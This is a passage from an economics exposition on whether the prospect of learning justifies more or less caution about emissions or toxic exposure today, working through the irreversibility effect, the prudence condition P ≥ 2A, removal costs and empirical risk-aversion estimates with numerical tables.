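The limit on b works like the constraint in the site example, since the total can never fall below what the planner has already emitted. But today's emissions also reduce the value of later emissions, because a later unit does more harm when more gas is already in the air. If every unit did the same harm regardless of the total, payoffs would be separable and learning would not change the best a.

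### Why an informed planner can emit more

Suppose the benefits are a − a²/2 and b − b²/2, and the damage is x(a + b)²/2. A planner who ignored the damage would emit 1 unit in each period. To begin with, allow b to be negative, so that nothing limits the later choice.

Because damage is proportional to x, only its average matters to the planner after the signal. Call that average m.

1. An extra unit of b brings a benefit of 1 − b and causes expected damage of m(a + b). The planner makes these equal by choosing b = (1 − ma)/(1 + m).
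2. Total emissions are then a + b = (1 + a)/(1 + m).
3. An extra unit of a causes expected damage of m(a + b), which equals (1 + a)m/(1 + m).
4. The best a makes the average of this marginal damage equal to the benefit of an extra unit today, 1 − a.

The fraction m/(1 + m) rises with m, but more and more slowly, so marginal damage is concave in m. A better signal spreads m more widely around the same average, which lowers the average marginal damage and raises the best a.

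Suppose x is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability. Without learning, m is 1 and the planner emits 0.333 in each period. The table shows what would change if the planner learned x before choosing b, with a held at 0.333.

| Severity x | b without learning | Damage from an extra unit of a | b with learning | Damage from an extra unit of a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.556 | 0.444 |
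| 1.5 | 0.333 | 1.000 | 0.200 | 0.800 |
| Average | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.378 | 0.622 |

After good news the planner emits more, so a unit emitted today does 0.111 more damage than it would without learning. After bad news the planner cuts back, so the same unit does 0.2 less damage. The cut in b is smaller than the increase, but each unit is three times as harmful after bad news. A unit emitted today therefore does less expected damage, and the best a rises from 0.333 to 0.364.

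At the new best choices, average total emissions rise from 0.667 to 0.727, but expected damage falls from 0.222 to 0.215 because the informed planner emits most when emissions do the least harm.

Karp and Zhang (2006), in *Regulation with anticipated learning about environmental damages*, proved a similar result for a quadratic model with many periods, in which a regulator may receive new information repeatedly. For any given beliefs, expecting more opportunities to learn raises the optimal level of current emissions. They compare the effect to optimism, because when the regulator can respond to news, bad news does less harm and good news is more valuable. In the example above, a planner who expected to learn nothing but estimated the average severity at 0.875 instead of 1 would also emit 0.364.

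If the regulator later discovers that damage is worse than it had thought, it will cut emissions further than one that never learns. The result also depends on the curves being quadratic, and Salanié and Treich show that other curves can cancel or reverse it.

The model compares the best policy with learning to the best policy without it, and neither need resemble what governments are doing. In the example, a planner that doesn't expect to learn should cut emissions by 67% from the level it would choose if it ignored the damage, and one that expects to learn should cut them by 64%. The finding is easy to misread as a case against cutting emissions. Times Higher Education reported Ulph and Ulph's work as a claim that cutting carbon dioxide would be economically damaging and that emitting more might even be beneficial.

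### When the planner cannot undo past emissions

Suppose again that b cannot fall below zero. This limit makes no difference in the first example, because the planner still wants to emit 0.182 after bad news. It can matter if bad news is rarer but much worse.

Suppose x is 2.5 with a 99% chance and 52.5 with a 1% chance, for an average of 3. Without learning, the planner emits 0.143 in each period. If it will learn x and can adjust b freely, it emits 0.165 now. If x turns out to be 52.5, it will want to remove 0.143 of those 0.165 units. If it will learn x but cannot remove any emissions, it emits 0.131 now, less than without learning.

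The next table shows why, using a planner that emits 0.143 now. It splits the expected damage from an extra unit of a between the two possible severities, and each figure is already multiplied by the probability of that severity.

| | Mild, x = 2.5 | Severe, x = 52.5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 0.707 | 0.150 | 0.857 |
| Learning, b adjusts freely | 0.808 | 0.011 | 0.819 |
| Learning, b cannot be negative | 0.808 | 0.075 | 0.883 |

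Learning that the danger is mild leads the planner to emit more later, which adds 0.101 to the expected damage from an extra unit emitted today. Learning that it is severe leads the planner to stop emitting, which subtracts only 0.075, so the extra unit does more expected damage with learning than without it. A full response to severe danger would subtract 0.139, but emissions cannot go below zero.

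The same limit explains why Ulph and Ulph could not apply either of Epstein's conditions. With a at 0.143, the planner emits later only if m is below 7. Below 7, marginal damage follows the flattening curve from the first example. Above 7, b stays at 0 and marginal damage rises linearly with m. Its slope jumps from 0.018 to 0.143 at 7. The gain from extra emissions today, which is the benefit minus this damage, is therefore convex in m below 7 but has a concave kink at 7.

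A modest signal can therefore have the opposite effect to a very good one. Suppose the planner will learn only the result of a study with a 20% chance of raising an alarm. An alarm would raise the chance of the severe case from 1% to 5%, and the absence of an alarm would rule it out. The average severity would be 5 after an alarm and 2.5 without one, and neither is high enough to make the planner want to undo anything.

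| Signal before the second choice | Later values of m | Best a |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0.143 |
| Study | 2.5 or 5 | 0.151 |
| Perfect | 2.5 or 52.5 | 0.131 |

The planner should emit more if it expects the study than if it expects to learn nothing, but less if it expects to learn the truth. The danger and today's belief are the same in all three rows.

### How rare and how severe the news must be

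We can vary the chance of the severe case and adjust its severity so that the average stays at 3. The mild severity remains 2.5, and the planner will learn x perfectly. Without learning, the best a is 0.143 in every row.

| Chance of severe case | Severity | Best a if b adjusts freely | Best a if b cannot be negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.5 | 0.145 | 0.145 |
| 10% | 7.5 | 0.155 | 0.149 |
| 5% | 12.5 | 0.160 | 0.140 |
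| 1% | 52.5 | 0.165 | 0.131 |

In the second row, severe news would make the planner want to take back some of its emissions, but learning still favours emitting more. Learning favours emitting less only when the wish to undo past emissions outweighs the gain from adjusting later ones. With these numbers, the two effects cancel when the severe case has a 1 in 15 chance and a severity of 10.

Ulph and Ulph derived their own sufficient condition for the irreversibility effect. In this model, the effect is guaranteed if the planner would emit nothing later even without learning, perhaps because it expects clean energy to have made emissions almost worthless by then. News can then only increase b, and any increase would make today's emissions more harmful, so learning cannot raise the best a. This condition never holds in the examples above, because the benefits are the same in both periods and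 a planner who learns nothing emits equally in each. Yet learning still justifies more caution in the last two rows of the table, so the condition is not necessary.

### Would anyone want negative emissions?

Simulations are one way to test Gollier and colleagues' doubt that society would ever want negative emissions. Ulph and Ulph added uncertainty, learning and irreversibility to an empirical climate model by the economist David Maddison. They found that for most parameter values, the prospect of better information reduces the best current cut in emissions. Karp and Zhang report that the limit on b mattered in these simulations only for extreme parameter values, and that learning could then raise or lower the cut. When the limit did not matter, learning lowered the cut, usually slightly.

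Other calculations support this doubt. Karp and Zhang's model has no floor on emissions, so they checked how likely their regulator was to choose emissions below zero, and found a probability not measurably different from zero. They also report that Kolstad reached a similar conclusion with DICE, a widely used model of the economy and the climate. For reasonable parameters, the floor did not matter if a country could reverse its investment in pollution control, and learning then had a negligible effect on the best cut in emissions.

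These results are only as reliable as the models' assumptions about how bad the news could be. In the example above, a 1% chance of very severe damage is enough to reverse the answer, and a study that gave little weight to such cases would miss the reversal. Karp and Zhang acknowledge that their model excludes catastrophic changes. They conjecture that learning about the risk of a catastrophe would encourage cuts today, which they say could weaken or even overturn their result.

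The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) describes it as almost certain that 22% of emitted carbon dioxide will stay in the atmosphere for thousands of years. This persistence makes each tonne more damaging, which is a reason to emit less with or without learning. But it strengthens the irreversibility effect only if future news could make people want to remove the gas faster than it disappears by itself.

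If a later planner could remove carbon cheaply, the limit would disappear, and so would the extra caution.

The cost of removal determines how much of the caution remains. Suppose, in the example with a 1% chance of severe damage, the planner can remove gas later for c per unit. The first unit of emissions is the most valuable and is worth 1, so at c = 2 removing a unit costs twice that. If the planner learns that the damage is severe, they will remove gas until the damage from one more unit falls to c.

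| Cost of removing a unit | Best a with learning |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.160 |
| 5 | 0.142 |
| 7 or more | 0.131 |

Learning favours higher emissions today if the removal cost c is below about 4.9, and lower emissions if c is above that. If c is 7 or more, the planner would not remove anything, so the option to remove has no effect.

Cheap removal also has to be available on a large scale soon after the news arrives. If c is 2, the planner would need to remove about three-quarters of its first-period emissions. If the technology might fail, today's planner should count on only part of the benefit.

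People can also reduce the harm without removing the gas, for example by building sea walls. Ingham, Ma and Ulph (2007), in *Climate change, mitigation and adaptation with uncertainty and learning*, found that such adaptation weakens the effect of the limit on emissions.

### When pollution control is irreversible too

So far the planner has been free to emit more after good news. It loses some of that freedom if it has already sunk money into pollution control. Kolstad weighed this kind of irreversibility against the irreversibility of lasting damage.

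To add a simple version of this to the example, suppose that a planner who cuts emissions now must scrap the power stations that produced them, so b cannot be higher than a. The table shows the best a with perfect learning under each combination of limits.

| Limits on later emissions b | x = 0.5 or 1.5 | x = 2.5 or 52.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 0.333 | 0.143 |
| Learning, no limits | 0.364 | 0.165 |
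| Learning, b cannot be below zero | 0.364 | 0.131 |
| Learning, b cannot be above a | 0.429 | 0.166 |
| Learning, both limits | 0.429 | 0.160 |

If the planner learns nothing, it emits the same amount in both periods, so neither limit affects its choice. With learning, sunk investment makes the case for emitting more today much stronger in the first column, where good news is as likely as bad, because higher emissions now keep open the option of emitting more later.

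In the second column, sunk investment outweighs irreversible pollution when both limits apply. The planner has a 99% chance of wanting to emit slightly more later than it does now, and a 1% chance of badly wanting to undo its past emissions. The limit on increasing emissions also removes a reason for caution. Severe damage led to lower emissions today partly because a planner who received good news would add to the stock later, but under this limit it can add very little.

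The result changes if the planner can reverse part of the investment, for example by reopening some of the power stations. Suppose later emissions can exceed today's by up to s. Learning favours higher emissions today if s is below about 0.036, a quarter of what the planner would emit now without learning, because sunk investment then matters more than irreversible pollution. Above that level, irreversible pollution matters more and learning favours lower emissions. In general, sunk investment matters most when good news is likely and the equipment is hard to retire, and irreversible pollution matters most when severe news would make the planner want to remove gas that nobody can remove.

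In *Pollution Reduction, Environmental Uncertainty, and the Irreversibility Effect*, Saphores and Carr study the same conflict with a planner who can choose any time to make a single cut in emissions. The cost of the cut cannot be recovered, and the stock of pollution varies randomly. When this uncertainty is small, they find no simple irreversibility effect, because the two kinds of irreversibility work in opposite directions. When it is large enough, the planner should cut emissions immediately. They contrast this with Pindyck's finding that greater uncertainty about the social cost of pollution is a reason to delay.

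In their model, though, a more variable stock of pollution both gives the planner more to learn and raises expected damage, because high levels do disproportionate harm. Part of the case for cutting pollution at once therefore comes from the larger risk, so their result doesn't isolate the effect of learning.

Some policies commit a country to more than others. Kolstad's simulations in *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation* suggest that a temporary carbon tax may be better than a permanent one. Expecting to learn can also be a reason to spend more now on some protective investments. Karp and Zhang give the example of research that would let society respond more flexibly to later findings about warming, since better information could make that research more valuable. But they also note that a planner who will soon learn which technology is needed might do better to wait.

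## How does attitude to risk decide the direction?

The planner in the climate example is risk-neutral, so the direction depends only on the benefit and damage curves. Gollier and colleagues instead simplify by assuming that every unit of exposure does the same damage, however much has built up, and in their model whether learning calls for more or less caution depends on society's attitude to risk.

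Gollier and colleagues tested the precautionary principle. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Gollier and colleagues interpret this to mean that society should take at least as much precaution when it expects science to progress as when it does not. They find that this holds only under restrictive, though plausible, conditions.

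### A useful good that may be toxic

Society consumes a units of a free good now and b units later. The good may turn out to be toxic, like asbestos, and a fraction d of what people consume now will still do harm later. Each toxic unit costs x units of later consumption. The payoff is

u(a) + v(b − x(da + b)),

where u and v are the utility of consumption now and later. Each extra unit of consumption adds less utility than the one before.

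In their simulations, society also has 100 units of other consumption in each period, d is 0.9, and x is 0.8 or 1.15 with equal probability. Consuming a unit later therefore brings a net gain of 0.2 if toxicity is low and a net loss of 0.15 if it is high.

The model is easier to follow if the planner chooses the accumulated exposure, S = da + b, instead of b. Later consumption is then

w = 100 − da + (1 − x)S.

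The later decision is now like a bet. S is the stake, and 1 − x is the gain or loss on each unit staked. Consuming one more unit now leaves society d units poorer when it makes the bet, so the gain from a little more exposure today is

j_a(a, p) = u′(a) − d × the average of v′(w).

Here v′(w) is marginal utility, the value of one more unit of later consumption. Only this term depends on what the planner learns, so learning moves the best a in the opposite direction to average marginal utility.

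### Risk aversion and prudence

Two measures describe the shape of the utility function:

A = −v″(w) / v′(w) and P = −v‴(w) / v″(w).

A is absolute risk aversion, which measures how fast marginal utility falls as consumption rises. A planner with a higher A needs a larger payment to accept a small gamble. P is absolute prudence, which the economist Miles Kimball introduced in 1990. If P is positive, spreading later consumption more widely around the same average raises its average marginal utility, so a prudent person consumes less now when the future becomes riskier.

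Gollier and colleagues' main result is that, when the planner can adjust b freely, learning is guaranteed to lower present consumption only if prudence is at least twice risk aversion (P ≥ 2A). This condition is sufficient for some utility functions and some kinds of risk, but not for all.

Economists often assume that relative risk aversion, which is A multiplied by consumption w, is a constant R. Marginal utility is then w^(−R), which gives A = R/w and P = (R + 1)/w. The ratio P/A equals 1 + 1/R, which is 3 when R is 0.5, 2 when R is 1 and 1.5 when R is 2. The condition therefore requires R to be no more than 1.

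This is a demanding condition. Most economists accept that people become more willing to take a given gamble as they grow richer, but this assumption only requires P to be at least as large as A.

### A richer but riskier future

Learning lets the planner make a better choice of later consumption, b, which makes society richer on average and gives it less reason to hold back now. It also makes b vary more, because the planner will consume a lot after good news and little after bad news. That makes the future riskier, and a prudent society responds by holding back.

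For small risks, we can calculate the size of each effect and see where the 2 in the condition comes from. Let y = 1 − x be the net gain from a unit of exposure, and let m = (average of y)² / (average of y²), which measures how attractive the bet is.

1. The best stake S is roughly (average of y) / (A × average of y²).
2. The bet raises average consumption by S × (average of y), or m/A. Each extra unit of consumption lowers marginal utility by a fraction A, so the gain in wealth lowers it by a fraction m.
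3. The bet also gives consumption a variance of about S² × (average of y²), or m/A². This raises average marginal utility by a fraction ½ × A × P × m/A², which is m × P/(2A).
4. Together, the two effects change average marginal utility by a fraction m × (P/(2A) − 1).

A better signal raises the average of m, because the planner can bet more after good news and stop after bad news, but it also adds risk. If P is greater than 2A, the extra risk outweighs the extra wealth, so average marginal utility rises and the best a falls. If P is less than 2A, the extra wealth matters more and the best a rises.

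The next table uses the severities from the simulations and a signal that moves the probability of low toxicity from 50% to either 30% or 70%. In the table, a is fixed at 0 and S cannot fall below zero. Marginal utility is 1 when society is certain to have 100 units.

| Relative risk aversion R | Average later consumption, no learning | Average later consumption, learning | Average marginal utility, no learning | Average marginal utility, learning |
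|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 104.2 | 125.0 | 1.010 | 1.070 |
| 1 | 102.1 | 115.0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 101.0 | 107.8 | 0.995 | 0.962 |

All three planners expect to be richer with learning. But after good news, the planner with R = 0.5 bets so heavily that later consumption will be either 205 or 21. That planner has a strong reason to consume less now, in case the bet goes wrong. The planner with R = 2 bets much less, and later consumption will be either 133 or 75.

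### Why the effects cancel under logarithmic utility

When R is 1, utility is the logarithm of consumption, and the two effects cancel exactly even for large risks. The proof starts from the planner's later choice. The best S makes the average of y × w^(−R) zero, since otherwise the planner would gain by betting a little more or less. If we multiply w = (100 − da) + yS by w^(−R) and take averages, the term in S disappears:

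average of w^(1−R) = (100 − da) × average of w^(−R).

The right-hand side is average marginal utility multiplied by a number that does not depend on the belief. If R is 1, the left-hand side always equals 1. Average marginal utility is then 1/(100 − da) after any signal, so learning cannot change today's choice.

The same equation gives the direction in the other cases. Utility is w^(1−R)/(1 − R), and better information never lowers its average. If R is below 1, w^(1−R) is a positive multiple of utility, so learning can only raise average marginal utility and lower a. If R is above 1, the multiple is negative, so learning can only lower average marginal utility and raise a.

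The household in Epstein's savings example has the same threshold for a similar reason. In both models, consuming more today leaves less wealth for a later choice that learning will improve.

Gollier and colleagues suggest that this could explain why learning had little or no effect on the best policy in some well-known climate models, such as William Nordhaus's. Many of these models assumed logarithmic utility and put no limit on undoing past emissions.

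### How far the condition reaches

Gollier and colleagues give three cases in which comparing P with 2A settles the direction when the planner can adjust b freely.

- **Linear risk tolerance.** Risk tolerance is 1/A, and economists call utility functions for which it is a straight line in consumption HARA, short for hyperbolic absolute risk aversion. The slope of the line is P/A − 1, so the condition holds if risk tolerance rises by at least one unit for each extra unit of consumption.
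- **Small risks.** The average gain from a unit of exposure must be small compared with its spread, so that the planner never makes a very large bet. The approximation above then becomes exact in the limit.
- **Two possible severities.** The danger is either mild or severe, and the signal can be of any quality.

HARA covers most of the utility functions that economists use, including every function with constant relative risk aversion. It also includes exponential utility, for which absolute risk aversion (A) is the same at every level of consumption. Prudence (P) then equals A, so learning always raises present consumption. Learning also raises present consumption under quadratic utility, which has no prudence.

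Gollier and colleagues prove that, for any utility function outside HARA, better information lowers the best a in some situations and raises it in others, depending on the risks society faces. Their proof begins with a signal that will reveal which of two risks society faces, where the best later choice is the same for both. This signal is useless, so it doesn't affect a. They then make one risk slightly larger and the other slightly smaller, in a way that leaves the uninformed planner's choice unchanged. Because risk tolerance is not linear outside HARA, they can find two risks for which this change makes learning favour less consumption now, while the opposite change makes it favour more.

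Satisfying P ≥ 2A is therefore not enough if there are three or more possible severities and utility is not HARA. Even so, a later proof showed that this model is one of the few in which the direction is ever definite. Gollier and colleagues also expect the three positive results to hold if the model has more periods or includes other, unrelated risks. They base this on work by Christopher Carroll and Kimball, who showed that if the utility function satisfies a condition of the form P ≥ kA, the value function generally does too.

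### Adding a ban on negative consumption

So far, the planner could take back earlier consumption after bad news. If b cannot be negative, the irreversibility effect from the classic case returns. Gollier and colleagues prove that this effect reinforces the precautionary effect in all three cases above, so P ≥ 2A still guarantees that learning lowers present consumption.

Their simulations use relative risk aversion of 0.5, 1 and 2. The table shows results from the same model for the strongest signal they consider, which moves the probability of low toxicity to 30% or 70%, and adds a row for risk aversion of 1.5. Without the ban, the planner can remove everything left over from the first period, but no more.

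| Relative risk aversion R | Best a, no learning | Best a, learning without the ban | Best a, learning with the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10.0 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 4.3 |
| 1.5 | 3.8 | 4.6 | 3.7 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 3.8 | 3.1 |

When risk aversion is 0.5, both effects favour caution. Gollier and colleagues report that consumption falls from 10 to 4 without the ban, and to below 2 with it. When risk aversion is 1, only the ban has an effect, lowering consumption by about a quarter.

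At 2, the effects conflict, and consumption can go up or down as the signal improves. With the ban, the best a rises from 2.91 without a signal to 3.03 with a signal that moves the belief to 43% or 57%. Up to that point, the planner does not want to take anything back after bad news, so the ban has no effect. With a slightly better signal, which moves the belief to 40% or 60%, the planner would want to take some back, and the ban lowers the best a to 3.00. With the strongest signal, the gain in wealth outweighs the effect of the ban, and the best a is 3.12.

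Once the ban applies, P ≥ 2A is sufficient but not necessary for learning to lower present consumption. In the row for 1.5, learning still lowers it slightly, although relative risk aversion is above the threshold. When R is close to 1, the wealth and precautionary effects nearly cancel, so even a moderate irreversibility effect can determine whether learning raises or lowers present consumption.

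### When the news is itself a loss

The same comparison between P and 2A can also give the opposite result. Gollier (2002), in *Optimal prevention of unknown risks*, studies a household that may suffer a loss in each period but does not know how likely a loss is. The household sees whether a loss happens, updates its estimate, and then decides how much to save. Spending on prevention makes the loss smaller if it occurs. Gollier compares this household with one that knows the probability of a loss, which is set equal to the first household's average estimate. The second household learns nothing from a loss.

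The household that learns spends more on prevention at the start if P is less than 2A, and less if P is greater than 2A. This is because it gets bad news about the risk exactly when it has just lost money. If P is less than 2A, a higher estimated risk makes savings more valuable. Preventing an early loss is then more worthwhile, because the loss would leave the household both poorer and in greater need of money.

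The effect can be large. In one of Gollier's simulations, relative risk aversion is 2 and the chance of a loss is either 1% or 50%, with equal probability. The household leaves itself exposed to a loss of 4.5% of its wealth, compared with 50.4% if it knew that the chance was 25.5%, the average of the two. It takes as much care as if it knew the chance was 48%. If the chance is instead 1% or 10%, uncertainty reduces the exposure only from 104% of wealth to 97%.

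News from scientists would have no such effect in this model if relative risk aversion were constant, because it would be no more likely to arrive when the household was poor. So to predict the direction from an estimate of P/A, we need to know whether people will learn from research or from accidents that have already made them worse off. The harm in Gollier's model also does not accumulate.

### What the evidence suggests about people's attitudes

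When Gollier and colleagues wrote, estimates of relative risk aversion ranged from 0.1 to 100. Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova (2025), in *Relative Risk Aversion*, later collected 1,021 estimates from 92 studies of how people spread consumption over time. After correcting for researchers' tendency to publish larger estimates, they put the average at 1 in economics and between 2 and 7 in finance.

The finance figures would mean that learning justifies less caution in the basic model without the ban. The economics figure is exactly at the threshold, but this does not show that learning has no effect. Power utility, the form with a constant R, ties dislike of risk to reluctance to move consumption between periods, as in Epstein's household model. *People Are Less Risk-Averse than Economists Think* (2022), an earlier version of the study, warns that an average of 1 does not justify assuming logarithmic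 utility. Logarithmic utility also requires the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, which measures willingness to move consumption between periods, to be 1, and the best estimate is about a third.

If we separate the two attitudes in Gollier and colleagues' model and keep the power form for each, the direction depends on willingness to move consumption over time, not on risk aversion. Whatever R is, better information makes a unit of later wealth worth more because the planner can use that wealth better. Learning therefore acts like a higher return on holding back. A planner with an elasticity above 1 responds by consuming less now, while one with an elasticity below 1 spends part of the gain today. In the example without the ban, with relative risk aversion of 1 and an elasticity of a third, the strongest signal raises the best a from 2.2 to 4.5. This fits Narain and colleagues' simulations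 of Epstein's household.

A few researchers have measured prudence as well as risk aversion. In *Higher Order Risk Attitudes, Demographics, and Financial Decisions*, Noussair, Trautmann and van de Kuilen (2011) asked 3,457 members of a representative Dutch panel and 109 students to choose between lotteries. In the prudence questions, participants had an equal chance of a high or a low income and had to accept an additional gamble with an average payoff of zero. They chose whether to face the gamble when their income was high or when it was low. Most chose to face it when their income was high, as a prudent person would.

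Their data give different answers about P/A depending on how one analyses them:

| Method | Relative risk aversion | Relative prudence | P/A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power utility, normal stakes | 0.89 | 1.89 | 2.1 |
| Power utility, high stakes | 0.94 | 1.94 | 2.1 |
| More flexible utility, normal stakes | 0.93 | 1.68 | 1.8 |
| More flexible utility, high stakes | 1.43 | 2.24 | 1.6 |

Under power utility, relative prudence always equals relative risk aversion plus 1, so the first two rows do not measure prudence independently. The flexible form does not impose this relation, and it gives a ratio of prudence to risk aversion below 2. But Noussair and colleagues also used specially designed lotteries to test directly whether relative prudence is above 2 and whether relative risk aversion is above 1. Participants' choices supported the first but not the second, which suggests a ratio above 2.

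In a laboratory savings experiment, Bostian found average relative risk aversion of 2.06 and average relative prudence of 3.90, a ratio of about 1.9, although individuals differed widely. *A Simple Approach for Measuring Higher-Order Risk Attitudes* reports an experiment that assumes no particular utility function. The most common range for both absolute risk aversion and absolute prudence was 0 to 0.14, which is too wide to tell whether prudence is more than twice risk aversion.

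These estimates do not establish that P is at least 2A, and the evidence on moving consumption between periods points towards less caution. The estimates also come from private choices about money. In the Dutch experiment, the normal stakes averaged about €70, and the high stakes, about €10,500, were hypothetical. A government choosing how much of a dangerous technology to allow might reasonably have a different attitude to risk.

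Gollier and colleagues offer one theoretical argument for assuming P ≥ 2A. Gérard Debreu and Tjalling Koopmans proposed measuring risk aversion by −v″/(v′)² instead of A. If risk aversion measured this way falls as people grow richer, P must be at least 2A. But in a later chapter on the precautionary principle, Gollier and Treich conclude that preserving more flexibility under greater uncertainty has "a weak economic basis", because there are other effects.

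### From lost consumption to lost lives

In Gollier and colleagues' model, the danger makes society poorer but everyone survives. Consuming less now helps people bear the damage later, and prudence matters because each unit saved is worth most when the damage is severe. Extra savings would help people much less if the danger killed them.

*Averting Catastrophes that Kill* explains the difference by the loss of utility, which is marginal when consumption falls but total for people who die. Martin and Pindyck (2019), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, estimate that society should be willing to give up 10% or more of its annual consumption to avoid major pandemics, partly because pandemics can also cause deep recessions. How much utility a person loses by dying depends on how much better it is to be alive than dead, which P and A don't measure. Adding the same amount to the utility of every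 level of consumption makes death worse by comparison but leaves P and A unchanged.

The result can even reverse. Suppose exposure brings a later benefit of √b to those who survive, death is worth 0, and the probability of death is x(da + b). Relative risk aversion is 0.5, so P = 3A, and learning would call for more caution in the consumption model. Let m now be the average of x after the signal.

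1. The planner chooses b to maximise (1 − m(da + b)) × √b, which gives b = (1 − mda)/(3m).
2. A little more exposure today raises the later probability of death by dm per unit. What society stands to lose is √b, so the expected harm is dm√b.
3. Substituting the best b gives d × √(m(1 − mda)/3).

This harm is concave in m, so a better signal lowers its average and raises the best a. Suppose x is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.25, and a is close to 0. The expected harm from a little more exposure today is 0.224d without learning and 0.209d if the planner will learn x. The planner cuts b after bad news, which leaves survivors with less to enjoy, so society has less to lose when the risk is highest.

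This example assumes that life is worth only what exposure adds to it. If people valued survival for other reasons, the planner would choose a much lower b, and the size of the effect would change. In models of AI extinction, relative risk aversion instead determines how much extra consumption is worth to people who are already rich.

Measures that make a harmful event less likely, rather than less severe, also need a separate analysis even when the event kills nobody. In *Self-Protection, Information and the Precautionary Principle*, Immordino (2000) finds that better information can raise or lower spending on such measures, but always lowers it if absolute risk aversion is constant.

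## Is there a general rule, or does the answer usually depend on details?

Comparing P with 2A shows whether better information raises or lowers the best a, but only in a few models. Salanié and Treich looked for a rule that would cover every model and that an analyst could apply directly to the payoff, without first working out the value function. The rule they found gives a definite answer only for a small class of payoffs. For every other payoff, better information raises the best a for some beliefs and signals and lowers it for others.

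### Rewriting the later choice

Today's exposure usually changes the decision-maker's best choice later. Salanié and Treich ask whether we can describe the later choice in different units, so that the best choice no longer depends on today's exposure.

In Ulph and Ulph's climate model, we can describe the later decision so that the best choice doesn't depend on earlier emissions. A planner who emitted a earlier and expects severity m chooses later emissions b so that the benefit of the last unit equals its expected damage, G′(b) = mD′(a + b). If we treat the planner as choosing the ratio B = G′(b)/D′(a + b) instead of b, the best B is always m. In the quadratic example, a planner who learns that m is 0.5 emits 0.556 if it emitted 0.333 earlier, and 0.5 if it emitted 0.5 earlier, but B is 0.5 in both cases.

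Such a rewriting exists only if there are two numbers, d and M, for which

U_ab + U_bb × d = M × U_b at every severity x.

Here U_b is the gain from a little more b, and U_ab and U_bb are the rates at which that gain changes as a and b rise. The number d is how far the best b moves when a rises by a small unit. The condition requires that when a rises slightly and b moves with it, the gain from more b changes by the same proportion, M, however severe the danger is. M and d can depend on a and b but not on x.

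If the condition holds and nothing limits b, the effect of learning depends on M + d_b, where d_b is the change in d as b rises. Learning raises the best a if this sum is positive for every a and b, lowers it if the sum is always negative, and has no effect on it if the sum is always zero.

The condition holds for every payoff that is linear in x, including those in the climate model and of the firm that orders machinery before hiring workers. Most other payoffs violate it. Salanié and Treich call payoffs that satisfy it "non-generic", which means roughly that almost any small change to one would make it violate the condition.

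Expecting to learn can either raise or lower the best current choice, a, when the value of information doesn't steadily rise or fall with a. For example, suppose the ideal later choice is b = a if the danger is mild and b = 1 − a if it is severe, with equal chances, and any other b loses the square of its distance from the ideal. Perfect information is then worth (a − 0.5)². This is zero at a = 0.5, where the same b is ideal in both cases, and 0.01 at either 0.4 or 0.6. Expecting to learn therefore moves the best a away from 0.5, lowering it if it would otherwise be just below 0.5 and raising it if it would be just above.

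Salanié and Treich's proof relies on points like this. When the condition fails, two beliefs lead to the same b at one level of exposure but to different ones at neighbouring levels. A signal that separates the two beliefs has no value at that level but some value just above and below it. The problem remains even for small changes in belief, because the ambiguity appears close to that point.

### Working out the sign for the climate model

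The payoff in the climate model is F(a) + G(b) − xD(a + b), so U_b = G′ − xD′. To apply the test:

1. Substitute into the condition: −xD″ + (G″ − xD″)d = M(G′ − xD′).
2. This must hold for every x, so the terms without x must match, and so must the terms with x. That gives G″d = MG′ and D″(1 + d) = MD′.
3. Let A_G = −G″/G′ and A_D = D″/D′, which measure how sharply the benefit and damage curves bend. Then d = −A_D/(A_G + A_D) and M = A_G × A_D/(A_G + A_D).
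4. Let P_G = −G‴/G″ and P_D = D‴/D″. Working out d_b and adding M gives a sum with the same sign as

(2A_G − P_G) + (2A_D − P_D).

The first bracket compares the same two measures as the test for P ≥ 2A. This planner is risk-neutral, so here the measures describe how quickly the benefit of emitting falls, not an attitude to risk.

With quadratic curves, P_G and P_D are zero and both brackets are positive, so learning raises emissions. Salanié and Treich point out that well-chosen logarithmic curves make the sum zero and square-root curves make it negative. The table gives an example of each, with S = a + b and severity again 0.5 or 1.5 with equal chance. The benefit of emitting has the same form in both periods.

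| Benefit of emitting b | Damage from a total of S | Sign of the sum | Best a, no learning | Best a, perfect learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b − b²/2 | xS²/2 | Positive | 0.333 | 0.364 |
| log b | −x log(1 − S) | Zero | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 2√b | −2x√(1 − S) | Negative | 0.333 | 0.319 |

In the last two rows, marginal damage rises without limit as the total approaches 1. With the square-root curves and a held at 0.333, good news leads the planner to raise the total from 0.667 to 0.867. Because this is close to the limit, a unit emitted today does 0.50 more damage than it would have without learning. After bad news the planner cuts back, and the same unit does only 0.39 less damage. In the quadratic example, the reduction after bad news was larger than the increase after good news.

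A payoff can also satisfy the condition without the effect always having the same direction. If benefits are 2√b and damage is xS²/2, the sum is positive when later emissions, b, are more than a third of current emissions, a, and negative when they are less. The direction then depends on how much the planner expects to emit later compared with now.

In another of Salanié and Treich's applications, a company protects its capital before it learns how likely an accident is. It leaves a share a unprotected and later builds an amount b of capital. An accident, which has probability x, destroys the unprotected share, so a small increase in a raises the expected loss by bx per unit. If the profit from capital is logarithmic, the company builds half as much when an accident is twice as likely. The expected loss from exposure is then the same after any news, so learning has no effect on the best a.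 If profit has the power form and is less curved than a logarithm, the company builds much more after good news. This makes protection more valuable, so the prospect of learning lowers the best a. If profit is more curved than a logarithm, the prospect of learning raises it.

When the decision-maker is risk-averse, the payoff is no longer linear in x, and the condition becomes much harder to meet. In Gollier and colleagues' model, it holds only if risk tolerance is linear in consumption, which confirms their result. The two papers define γ differently. Salanié and Treich use it for the slope of risk tolerance, and find that learning raises exposure if γ is below 1. If relative risk aversion is a constant R, this γ equals 1/R. Gollier and colleagues use γ for a parameter that equals R in that case, and find that learning lowers consumption if γ is between 0 and 1. The two findings are consistent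 because, with constant R, the first applies when R is above 1 and the second when R is below 1.

### When undoing a choice is expensive but possible

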